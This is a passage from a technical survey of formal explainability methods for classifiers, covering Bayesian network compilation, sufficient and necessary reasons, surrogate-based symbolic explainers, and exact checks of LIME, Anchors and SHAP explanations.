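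Even so, Marques-Silva and colleagues listed the reasons 4 to 20 times faster than with the diagrams, not counting the time to compile the diagrams. For naive Bayes, a diagram is therefore worth building mainly for questions about the whole classifier. But the sorting method requires each feature to have a fixed weight, which is not true of Bayesian networks in general.

### Networks of any structure

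In a general Bayesian network, features can depend on each other even within a class. A positive blood test may be stronger evidence if the patient also has a fever, so we can't just add up a separate weight for each feature. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended compilation to such networks.

Their algorithm looks for a hidden variable (one that is neither a feature nor the class) that separates the class and the features already tested from the features still to come. Once it finds one, the tested features can affect the rest of the calculation only through that variable, and the algorithm can again use intervals to find equivalent nodes. This divides the features into blocks. Within a block, the algorithm can't merge nodes and has to try every combination.

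The size of the largest block therefore strongly affects the running time. In Shih's experiments on one network, a classifier with 27 features and a largest block of 10 took 11 seconds. Another with 30 features and a largest block of 21 took 41 minutes.

Zhang and Darwiche instead try to settle a decision before looking at all the features. Their algorithm also works for more than two classes. It arranges the features in a feature tree, which groups the network's variables into overlapping clusters. Cutting a suitable link splits the features into $\mathbf{U}$, on the same side as the class, and $\mathbf{V}$, on the other side. The two clusters that the link joined share the hidden variables $\mathbf{S}$, which carry all the information between the two sides.

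Suppose the algorithm has set the features in $\mathbf{U}$ to the values $\mathbf{u}$ and wants to know whether class $i$ can still beat class $j$. For any values $\mathbf{v}$ of the remaining features, the difference between the two classes is

$$P(y_i, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) - P(y_j, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \big[P(y_i, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{s}) - P(y_j, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{s})\big]\, P(\mathbf{v} \mid \mathbf{s})$$

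The remaining features appear only in $P(\mathbf{v} \mid \mathbf{s})$, which can't be negative. If every bracket is zero or negative, class $i$ can't beat class $j$, whatever values the remaining features take. If every bracket is positive for every rival class, class $i$ is certain to win. In both cases, the algorithm can stop without trying any values of $\mathbf{V}$.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the hidden variable is whether a patient has an infection. After the first few tests, disease A has a joint probability of 0.02 with an infection and 0.01 without, while disease B has 0.05 and 0.04. Subtracting B's probability from A's gives −0.03 in both cases, so A can no longer become more probable than B. If B's probability without an infection were 0.005, the differences would be −0.03 and +0.005, and the algorithm would have to continue. A could still become more probable, but only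 if the remaining results were more than six times as likely without an infection as with one. If no possible results were that one-sided, A would already be ruled out and the algorithm would do some unnecessary work, but its final answer would still be exact.

This shortcut requires hidden variables between the class and the features. A naive Bayes network has none, so the algorithm could never stop early, and Chan and Darwiche's merging remains the better method there.

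Zhang and Darwiche compared their algorithm with the 2019 method on 554 problems from five networks, with 13 to 30 features each. Within a limit of four hours per problem, the new algorithm solved 492 and the 2019 method solved 166. All the problems had two classes, because the 2019 method can't handle more.

They also give results for four hard problems from a network with 22 yes/no features, which have about 4.2 million possible instances.

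| Class variable | Time, 2019 method | Time, new method | Nodes, 2019 method | Nodes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The older running times are identical to those in Shih's thesis, so they probably come from a different computer. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain speedups of 14 to almost 1,000 times, and the comparison on 554 problems used the same machine for both methods. The results are strong evidence that early stopping helps on these networks. But the largest problems had only 30 features, and the running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

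### Necessary reasons

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, derives the sufficient and necessary reasons for a decision from a single formula, the complete reason. This is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and mentions only feature values that the instance has. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of these values that makes the complete reason true, which is enough to keep the decision in place. The necessary reasons are the minimal sets whose loss would make the complete reason false, so they identify what would have to change to reverse the decision.

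For the applicant with all four features, the complete reason is $WG \lor WFE \lor FEG$. Making it false requires removing at least one feature from each of the three parts. The smallest sets of features that do this are $\{W, F\}$, $\{W, E\}$, $\{W, G\}$, $\{F, G\}$ and $\{E, G\}$. A perfect local decision tree would give the same five changes as counterfactual rules.

Zhang and Darwiche's output is a formula designed to make complete reasons easy to compute. It is built from "and" and "or", and the parts of each "or" never share a feature, so an algorithm can process the parts separately and combine the results. This takes time proportional to the formula's size. Listing all the sufficient or necessary reasons can still take much longer, since there may be exponentially many.

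They illustrate this with a network that diagnoses a disease as type 0, 1 or 2. The features are blood pressure and heart rate, which can each be low, normal or high, and a CT scan, which can be positive or negative. One patient has high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan, and the classifier diagnoses type 2. The complete reason for this diagnosis is that blood pressure is high and that either the heart rate is normal or the scan is positive.

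This gives two sufficient reasons:

- high blood pressure and a normal heart rate;
- high blood pressure and a positive scan.

It also gives two necessary reasons. One is that the blood pressure is high. The other is that the heart rate is normal or the scan is positive, so reversing the diagnosis this way requires changing both the heart rate and the scan result.

When features have more than two values, a necessary reason doesn't show which new value would reverse the decision. Changing the patient's blood pressure to normal reverses the diagnosis, but changing it to low does not. Darwiche therefore recommends general necessary reasons, which can mention several values of a feature. This patient has two. The first is that blood pressure is low or high. The second is that the scan is positive or the heart rate is normal or high. Any change that makes either reason false is certain to reverse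 the diagnosis.

With three classes, it also matters what the new diagnosis would be. To find changes that lead to type 0, Zhang and Darwiche merge types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and compute the general necessary reasons for that class. They combine these with the reasons for type 2 to get the following results for the patient.

| Change | New diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure to normal | type 1 |
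| Scan to negative and heart rate to low | type 0 |
| Heart rate to low and blood pressure to low or normal | type 0 |
| Scan to negative and blood pressure to normal | type 0 |

One change can therefore move the patient to type 1, but moving the patient to type 0 takes two changes. These changes are certain to have the stated effect on the classifier, which LORE's counterfactual rules could not guarantee.

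## Carrying the symbolic approach to arbitrary black boxes

Most models are not Bayesian network classifiers, so the compilers described so far can't handle them. There are three other ways to get a symbolic or Bayesian network explanation. One is to learn a Bayesian network from the model's outputs, which gives no guarantees. Another is to fit an ordinary surrogate, translate it into logic and reason about it exactly, but the guarantees apply only to the surrogate. The last is to translate the model itself, which keeps the guarantees but only works for some types of model.

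### Learning a Bayesian network around one prediction

LINDA-BN, by Moreira and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. It assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. It makes 300 copies of the instance, shifting each feature at random by up to 0.1 in either direction, and labels them with the black box. It then sorts each feature's values into quartiles, four bins with equal numbers of copies, because the Bayesian network's probability tables need discrete values.

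The next step is to find a graph that fits the copies and their labels. LINDA-BN uses greedy hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time and keeps a change only if it improves a score. The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC} = \log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{network}) - \frac{\log n}{2}\, k$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies and $k$ is the number of free probabilities in the network's tables. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. With 300 copies, each probability lowers the score by 2.85 points. An arrow between a four-bin feature and a yes/no class adds three probabilities, so it must improve the fit by at least 8.6 points to raise the score.

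If the finished network has more than 10 nodes, LINDA-BN shows only the Markov blanket of the class, which consists of the class's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Anyone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about the class from the rest of the network. In the network D → A → class → B ← C, for example, the blanket is A, B and C. D is left out because it is related to the class only through A.

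The arrows do not show causes. BIC gives the same score to an arrow from a feature to the class and to the reverse arrow, because both describe the same association. Arrows between features are even easier to misread, because LINDA-BN varies each feature separately, which makes the features independent in the copies even if they are strongly related in real patients. An arrow from blood glucose to body mass index would therefore not be evidence that the two are related in patients. It could be due to chance or to the way the search represented the black box's outputs.

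### Four rules for trusting a prediction

Moreira and colleagues use the network to judge how far to trust the black box's prediction.

| Rule | What the network looks like | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | Features point to the class, and the predicted class has a probability close to 1 | Trust the prediction |
| 2. Unreliable | The class is independent of every feature | Treat the prediction as wrong |
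| 3. Contrast effect | The network favours a different class from the black box | Check the features |
| 4. Uncertainty | The network favours the same class, but with a probability well below 1 | Check the features |

The probability in these rules is roughly the share of the 300 copies that the black box assigns to the class, so one could apply rules 3 and 4 by counting labels, without learning a network. The rules mainly measure how close the instance is to the decision boundary, and a black box can also be wrong about instances far from that boundary.

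Moreira and colleagues tested the rules on two neural networks, one for diabetes (73.8% accuracy) and one for breast cancer (98.4% accuracy). The table shows how often rule 1 applied to correct and incorrect predictions. A false negative is a patient whom the network wrongly classified as not having the disease.

| Data | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
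| Diabetes, training | 87% | 91% | 76% | 74% |
| Diabetes, test | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| Cancer, training | 99% | 88% | 100% | 17% |
| Cancer, test | 100% | 83% | 100% | none |

In the diabetes test set, false negatives were more likely to get the "high confidence" label than true positives. In the cancer data, every false positive got that label. Moreira and colleagues write that all correct cancer predictions fell under rule 1, but they report figures of 88% and 83% for true negatives.

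The smallest whole numbers that fit the diabetes test figures are 33 true positives, 25 true negatives, 7 false positives and 7 false negatives. If these are the real numbers, 59 of the 72 predictions had high confidence and 49 of those (83%) were correct, compared with 81% of all predictions, so the confidence label added almost no information.

Six of the seven contrast effects in the diabetes test set were correct predictions by the same count, although Moreira and colleagues also conclude that contrast effects mostly coincide with errors. Rules 3 and 4 together did somewhat better on the diabetes training data, where about 40% of the predictions they flagged were wrong, compared with 24% of all predictions. But they missed about three-quarters of the errors. They were most useful on the cancer training data, where five of the roughly 23 predictions they flagged were wrong, or about 22%,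 compared with the network's overall error rate of 1.6%.

The labels also depend on how much LINDA-BN changes the features. With very small changes, 92% of the diabetes cases fell under rule 1, but with changes of up to 0.5, almost 90% of the cases no longer did.

### What independence means

Under Rule 2, independence between the class and the features is a sign of error. But it can also arise simply because the black box gives all 300 copies the same label, since a class that never varies is independent of everything. Such a patient is probably far from the decision boundary, where the prediction is very stable, yet the prediction would be classed as wrong under Rule 2.

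Rule 1 has the opposite problem. It requires arrows from the features to the class, but when nearly all copies have the same label, the data can't support any. Even if all the copies with a different label fall in the same quartile of one feature, BIC favours an arrow between that feature and the class only if there are at least seven such copies among the 300.

Even so, rule 2 never applied in the main experiments, and one cancer network had six features pointing to a class with full confidence. A yes/no class with six four-bin parents needs a table of 4,096 probabilities, which carries a BIC penalty of about 11,700 points. No set of parents could improve the fit by more than 208 points. The software may have treated an unvarying class as having a single possible value, so that extra arrows added no penalty. In that case, the six arrows would not be evidence of which features the black box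 used.

Rule 2 applied to some diabetes cases when the features moved by more than 0.2, and the one example Moreira and colleagues show was a misclassification. If the outputs vary, independence may also mean that the search failed, because hill climbing adds one arrow at a time and can miss two features that matter only in combination.

Moreira and colleagues don't report how often the network's predictions match the black box's, which would be easy to measure on a fresh set of copies. There is reason to expect poor fidelity at the instance itself. The copies are spread evenly around it, so each of the instance's continuous features lies close to the median of the copies' values, near the border between the second and third bins, and which bin it falls into is largely chance.

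### Reasoning exactly about a random forest

*ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) uses a random forest as the local surrogate and gets explanations from it with a SAT solver. The method assumes yes/no features. It collects cases that differ from the instance in at most a set number of features, labels them with the black box and trains a small forest on them.

The method then translates the forest into a list of clauses that must all be true. For each path in a tree that ends in "no", it adds a clause that rules out that path. For example, if having work experience (W) but not the expected grades (G) leads to "no", the clause is "not W, or G". More clauses encode the rule that the forest outputs "yes" when enough of its trees do. The resulting formula is true for exactly those inputs for which the forest outputs "yes".

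If the forest classifies an instance as "no", the formula contradicts the instance's feature values. A minimal set of values that still contradicts the formula is a sufficient reason for the "no". A minimal set of values whose removal ends the contradiction is a counterfactual, because reversing those values changes the classification to "yes".

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that predicts a politician's party from 16 votes. The network classified one politician as a Democrat, and so did all three trees in the surrogate forest. The forest gave three sufficient reasons:

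- no on freezing physicians' fees and no on aid to El Salvador;
- no on aid to El Salvador and no on education spending;
- no on freezing physicians' fees, no on education spending and yes on the MX missile.

Each reason fixes the output of two trees, which is enough for a majority. Each of the four counterfactuals reverses two votes. All these explanations are correct for the forest, but it agreed with the neural network on only 91.7% of the nearby cases.

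These reasons are much shorter than those Shih and colleagues found by compiling a naive Bayes classifier for similar data, where each reason included at least nine votes. This is partly because the models differ and partly because the surrogate is simple. Its three trees test only eight of the 16 votes, so the reasons can't include the other eight, even if the neural network relies on them.

The sufficient reasons also cover voting records far from the politician's. A reason with two votes covers 16,384 possible records, but the forest was fitted only to records near this one. The solver's proof about the forest therefore extends to records where the forest may be a poor copy of the network. The counterfactuals are less risky because they stay close to the original record, and one query to the network can check each one.

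The university admissions classifier has the same problem even with a very accurate surrogate. The rule "admit if W and G" agrees with the classifier on 99% of applicants. Under the rule, lacking work experience is a sufficient reason for rejection. But the classifier admits applicants who lack only work experience, and they make up 0.8% of all applicants without it. The failure rate can be much higher for reasons that cover fewer people, because a surrogate with high average fidelity can still be wrong about much of a small group.

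The main experiments used neural networks that each recognise one handwritten digit in a black-and-white image of 784 pixels. For each image, Boumazouza and colleagues trained a forest of 10 trees on about 200 images that differed from it in at most 250 pixels. On average, the forests agreed with the networks 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the digit, but only 82% of the time on a breast cancer data set. It is unclear whether these figures come from new cases, which matters because trees up to 24 levels deep can nearly memorise 200 images.

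Translating a forest took about a second, but the average image had between 4,846 and 99,174 counterfactual explanations, depending on the digit, and one image had 640,868. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, accept that users can't work through so many. *ASTERYX* therefore ranks explanations by their length and by how many nearby cases share them. It also scores each feature by how many explanations include it. The most important features by this score matched SHAP's in 20–46% of cases.

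### Surrogates that match every case in a sample

Even 100% fidelity on a sample doesn't solve the problem. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) study what a method can guarantee if it has the black box's outputs for only a sample of cases. One natural approach is to find a minimal set of the instance's feature values that always occurs with the same class in the sample.

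One example uses a data set of 101 zoo animals. The antelope is classified as a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow as a bird because it has feathers. These explanations conflict, since an animal with both features would have to be both a mammal and a bird. The conflict can't be resolved from this sample because it contains no such animal.

Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can always give an explanation that uses only the instance's own feature values, is minimal for the sample and avoids such conflicts. A sample with two features and three classes is enough to show this.

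| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

The only minimal explanation for class A is that feature 2 is 1, and the only one for class B is that feature 1 is 1. If both features were 1, the instance would have to belong to both classes.

One of their solutions is to fit a decision tree that matches the black box on every case in the sample and then find exact sufficient reasons for the tree. Such a tree always exists, and an algorithm can find one quickly. Its explanations never conflict because a tree assigns only one class to each input. For the zoo animals, the antelope's explanation is still that it gives milk, but the crow's is now that it has feathers and gives no milk. Another conflict-free method, which uses no surrogate, needed 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope.

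But the tree's behaviour outside the sample is arbitrary. A tree that tested feathers first could also match all 101 animals. It would explain the crow by its feathers alone and the antelope by milk and a lack of feathers. The two trees would disagree about a feathered animal that gives milk, and neither shows what the black box would predict. Amgoud and colleagues accept that explanations of the surrogate may not hold for the black box.

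### Checking each explanation against the black box

*ReasonX* adds a way to test individual explanations. The tool translates each path of a surrogate tree into linear constraints and lets users add their own. Suppose a tree rejects everyone for whom $x_1 + x_2 < 5$, and an applicant has the value 2 for both features but can't change $x_1$. The tool computes that the applicant needs $x_2 \ge 3$, so the smallest sufficient change is to raise $x_2$ from 2 to 3. Users can also leave a feature's value unspecified and ask about everyone with $x_1 = 2$ at once.

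These answers are exact for the tree. The tool estimates how well a counterfactual rule holds for the black box by drawing 10,000 points from the region the rule describes and querying the black box on each. If the rule describes a single point, one query is enough.

In one example, the black box was an XGBoost model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The surrogate tree agreed with it on 92.1% of cases. For one person with a predicted income above $50,000, the tool found a rule that reversed the prediction, mainly by lowering the person's capital gain. This rule held for 99.8% of the sampled points, so it was much more reliable than the tree as a whole. But the points are spread evenly over the region and ignore correlations between features, so the figure could differ for real people.

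With trees of depth 3 on five data sets, global surrogates had a fidelity of 0.767–0.983 and local ones 0.874–0.994. High fidelity did not always make the local trees useful. On German credit data, they had a fidelity of 0.952, but the tool found a counterfactual rule for only 65% of people. For each of the rest, the black box probably gave all the artificial neighbours the same prediction. A tree that always predicts this class has perfect fidelity but no path to a different outcome.

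*ReasonX* also compares its tool with Anchors on income data, using global surrogates. The tool's rules had higher precision (0.964–0.988, against 0.887–0.930) and covered about two to four times as many people. But the tool found a rule for only 70–92% of people, depending on the settings, while Anchors found one for everyone. Leaving out the harder cases probably improved the tool's averages.

The tool's counterfactuals were also much closer to the original instance than those of DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals for each instance. With no added constraints, the average distance was 0.05–0.07, compared with 0.82–1.04 for DiCE. The comparison doesn't show how many of the tool's counterfactuals changed the black box's prediction. The closest ones lie on the tree's decision boundary, where a small error in the surrogate can make them fail.

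### Translating the model itself

A black box with an exact logical translation doesn't need a surrogate. The explanations are then guaranteed to hold for the model itself, but the method is no longer model-agnostic.

Decision trees are the easiest case. *ReasonX* describes two trees trained on different halves of the income data, representing a model before and after retraining. For one person, the old tree predicted a high income if their capital gain was above 5,095.5, but the new tree required a gain above 5,119. Advice to reach 5,100 would have stopped working after the retraining. The tool can avoid this by searching for changes that work for both trees.

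Random forests need no new method either. Boumazouza and colleagues translate their surrogate forests into formulas exactly, and the translation would also be exact if the forest were the black box. Their largest formula had 7,053 variables and 19,586 clauses, and they note that modern solvers can handle several million. But their forests had only 10 trees, while forests used for prediction often have hundreds. The formula grows roughly in proportion to the total size of the trees, but solving time can grow exponentially.

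Binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals can each take only two values, also have exact translations. Suppose the two values are +1 and −1. A neuron with inputs $x_j$, weights $w_j$ and bias $b$ outputs +1 if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j + b \ge 0$$

Each product $w_j x_j$ is +1 if the input matches its weight and −1 if it doesn't. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs match, the sum of the products is $m - (n - m) = 2m - n$, so the neuron outputs +1 if

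$$m \ge \frac{n - b}{2}$$

A neuron with five inputs and no bias therefore outputs +1 if at least three inputs match. Logic can express this condition the same way it expresses a vote among the trees of a forest. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so one formula can describe the whole network.

A SAT solver can use this formula directly, but each new question requires another search. Compiling the network into a decision diagram avoids these repeated searches, but the diagram may be too large to build. A diagram for a single neuron stays small because it only has to count matches, while one for a whole network has to track many neurons at once and can grow exponentially. *ASTERYX* mentions compilers for binarised networks but says compilation is hardly practical for large models.

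Converting even a modest diagram into clauses can be computationally demanding. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2020), in *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, measured this for artificial naive Bayes classifiers. They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, then wrote a clause for every path that ended in "no". The table shows averages.

| Features | Nodes in the diagram | Clauses | Time to write the clauses |
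|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 64 | 0.03 seconds |
| 16 | 370 | 2,598 | 2.7 seconds |
| 20 | 1,020 | 27,122 | 4 minutes |
| 22 | 2,546 | 123,878 | 7 minutes |
| 25 | 8,626 | 684,847 | 91 hours |

The clauses multiply because paths can share nodes in a diagram, but each path needs its own clause. In the admissions diagram, two groups of applicants reach the node for first-time status (F), those with only W so far and those with only G. Two paths lead from that node to rejection, so it accounts for four clauses. With more features, many more paths can reach each shared node.

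Many of these clauses are avoidable. Boumazouza and colleagues chose an encoding without extra variables so that explanations would mention only the classifier's features. An encoding with one extra variable per node needs only a few clauses per node, so the largest diagrams would need tens of thousands of clauses instead of 684,847. *ASTERYX* uses extra variables of this kind and keeps them out of the explanations by letting the solver remove only feature values. But a better encoding doesn't shrink the diagram, which was on average about 200 times as large with 25 features as with 10.

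The digit classifiers in the *ASTERYX* experiments were binarised neural networks, so Boumazouza and colleagues could in principle have translated them exactly into symbolic form and tested how many of the surrogate forests' explanations were true of the networks. They report only the forests' accuracy, so the share of correct explanations is unknown.

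## Checking approximate explanations against exact ones

A solver that can reason about a whole model can also check explanations from other methods. Given a list of features from LIME or Anchors, it searches for an input that has the same values for those features but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, the listed features are enough to determine the prediction.

### Do the listed features fix the decision?

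Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this test on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They translated each model into logical and arithmetic constraints, then used LIME and Anchors to explain the prediction for every distinct case in five data sets. They call an explanation "optimistic" if its features don't fix the prediction, "pessimistic" if they do but at least one is unnecessary, and "realistic" if they form a sufficient reason.

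In a small example with zoo animals, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The anchor for this prediction is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad also fits that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the anchor is optimistic.

| Data set | Optimistic, LIME | Optimistic, Anchors | Pessimistic, LIME | Pessimistic, Anchors | Realistic, LIME | Realistic, Anchors |
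|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both methods did well only on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the decision and sufficient reasons had 1.4 features on average. On German credit, sufficient reasons had 9.0 features on average and anchors had only 2.2, so most anchors were far too short.

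LIME's results depend on how many features one takes from its ranking. For the university applicant with all four features, LIME ranks grades (G) first, then work experience (W), first-time status (F) and the entrance exam (E). An explanation with G alone is optimistic, one with G and W is realistic, and one with G, W and F is pessimistic. Ignatiev and colleagues gave LIME the length of a sufficient reason for the same case, but LIME's users normally don't know this length.

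The solver can also repair an optimistic explanation. It starts with all the instance's feature values and drops each one that isn't needed to guarantee the prediction, trying to drop those outside the original explanation first. For the pit viper, this gives "no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail". Checking an explanation took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, and repairing one took 0.12 to 8.3 seconds. Finding the shortest possible reason was much slower for German credit, at 63 seconds.

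### How common are the exceptions?

A single exception makes an explanation optimistic, even if the explanation holds for millions of other inputs. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore estimated how common exceptions are for each anchor. They trained binarised neural networks on three data sets, translated the networks into logical formulas and generated anchors for 300 cases from each data set. For each anchor, they then used an approximate counting program to estimate the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction from the network.

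The Anchors software estimated the average precision at above 0.99. The table shows how far this estimate was from the counted share, first for all matching inputs and then for only those that differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Data set | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

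On the adult data, an anchor with a stated precision of 0.99 therefore held for only about 65% of the inputs it covers. But the count gives every combination of feature values equal weight, while Anchors estimates precision on a distribution that the user chooses. The two figures can differ a lot even when the estimate has no error. In the admissions example, the rule "W" has a precision of 81% among actual applicants, but the classifier admits only five of the eight combinations that include W, or 62.5%.

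*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) learns a distribution from the data instead of using equal weights. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 5s, anchors still fell well short of their target precision of 0.95. Equal weighting therefore probably does not fully explain the gaps, although the learned distribution also differs from the one that Anchors samples from.

### Newer comparisons

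*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tests anchors for image classifiers and finds that most fail even a more lenient criterion. Under this criterion, a set of pixels is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever the other pixels change by no more than a fixed amount.

| Images | Sufficient anchors | Time per anchor | Time per verified explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 25% | 0.56 s | 122 s |
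| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 3% | 1.17 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 17% | 0.14 s | 10,235 s |

The verified explanations come from a method that first merges neurons into a smaller network, in a way that ensures any set of pixels sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too coarse to settle whether a pixel matters, the method splits some of the neurons again. The method cut computing time by 36% to 56%, but explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours. The explanations were also long, containing on average 204 of a digit's 784 pixels with a limit of 100 seconds.

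Anchors also did poorly on neural networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as handling a helpdesk ticket. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gave the software 10 minutes per prediction. On two of the four data sets, it found anchors for at least 95% of predictions, but only 9% and 17% of those anchors passed a sufficiency test. On the other two, it found anchors for 26% and 4% of predictions, and 16% and 52% of these passed. The test checked random inputs rather than proving sufficiency, so it may have missed exceptions, and the true shares could be lower.

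Anchors for different cases can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats experiments from the original Anchors paper with three data sets and four types of model. Every combination produced pairs of anchors that can apply to the same input but predict different classes. These conflicts were most common for logistic regression and least common for random forests.

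Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate the problem with a story about two friends who apply for a loan. The bank approves one and rejects the other, and gives both the same reason, their age range and income range. They say that researchers have observed similar situations with a frequency of up to 99.7%. However, that figure is the share of optimistic anchors for German credit in the table above. An anchor is optimistic if some input contradicts it, and that input may not describe any real applicant.

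SHAP has a different problem. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives an example with three features and an average output of 13/16. Once feature 1 is fixed, the average is 1/2, and fixing the other features as well doesn't change it. Feature 1 lowers the average by 5/16 if it comes first and by 1/8 if it comes after feature 2 alone. It raises the average by 1/4 if it comes after feature 3 alone or last. SHAP's weighted average of these effects is

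$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{5}{16}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0$$

The other two features get scores of −1/16 and −1/4, so a reader would probably conclude that feature 1 doesn't matter.

A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a function for which SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows the same pattern in classification and regression. These examples show that a SHAP score of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Because they were constructed, they don't show how often such misleading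 scores occur in practice.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compares how the methods rank features in data about network attacks. The average rank correlation with an exact method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is weak evidence that SHAP and LIME are wrong, because a sufficient reason doesn't itself rank its features.

### Is sufficiency the right test?

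LIME's weights describe how the output changes near an instance, but the method doesn't ensure that the top features are sufficient. If those features fail a sufficiency test, people shouldn't read them as a sufficient reason, though the weights may still describe the neighbourhood well. A linear explanation can have a different guarantee, such as the requirement in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) that the linear model match the black box exactly at the instance. LIME doesn't require this, and the weighted surrogate for the four-feature applicant gave a probability of 1.053 instead of 0.997.

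Anchors allow exceptions by design. With a target precision of 95%, up to one matching input in 20 can have a different prediction, so a test that allows no exceptions will reject many anchors that work as intended. The model-counting study is fairer in this respect, though it uses a different distribution.

As *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out, sufficient reasons guarantee only the predicted class. W and G ensure admission, but the probability of "admit" for applicants who have both ranges from 0.906 to 0.997, depending on F and E. A list that includes F and E therefore helps explain the classifier's confidence, even though they are redundant for explaining the decision.

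The more serious difficulty is that a sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other features, including ones that never occur, such as a husband who has never married in income data. A solver may reject a useful explanation because of such a case, or add features to a reason just to rule that case out.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

One solution is to require a reason to hold only for inputs that satisfy known constraints. If $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$ means that an input satisfies them, a set of features $S$ is sufficient for the decision on instance $\mathbf{v}$ when

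$$\mathbf{x}_S = \mathbf{v}_S \text{ and } \varphi(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{imply} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{v})$$

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier decides which students to interview. Its reason for interviewing one student is that the student took courses P and A but not L. Since nobody can take A without P, the reason doesn't need to include P.

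Suppose similarly that only university applicants who passed the entrance exam can have the expected grades. The sufficient reason FEG for the four-feature applicant then shortens to FG, while WG and WFE stay the same. The constraint also rules out losing W and E, one of the five pairs of changes that would have led to rejection, because an applicant can no longer lose E and keep G.

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted such constraints automatically by searching for rules that have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married". They used these rules to reassess LIME, SHAP and Anchors on 62 versions of 24 data sets, with three types of model. The table shows the share of explanations that were sufficient, first without the rules and then with them. A decision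 list is an ordered series of if-then rules.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

About two-thirds of the anchors' failures disappear, so most of them depended on combinations that the rules exclude. SHAP's high scores are less impressive because Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose SHAP value supported the prediction, with no limit on length, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. For the four-feature applicant, the list would contain all four features, and a list of every feature is always sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

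The rules also made exact explanations shorter. The table shows the average length of the shortest sufficient reason, before and after adding the rules.

| Data set | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

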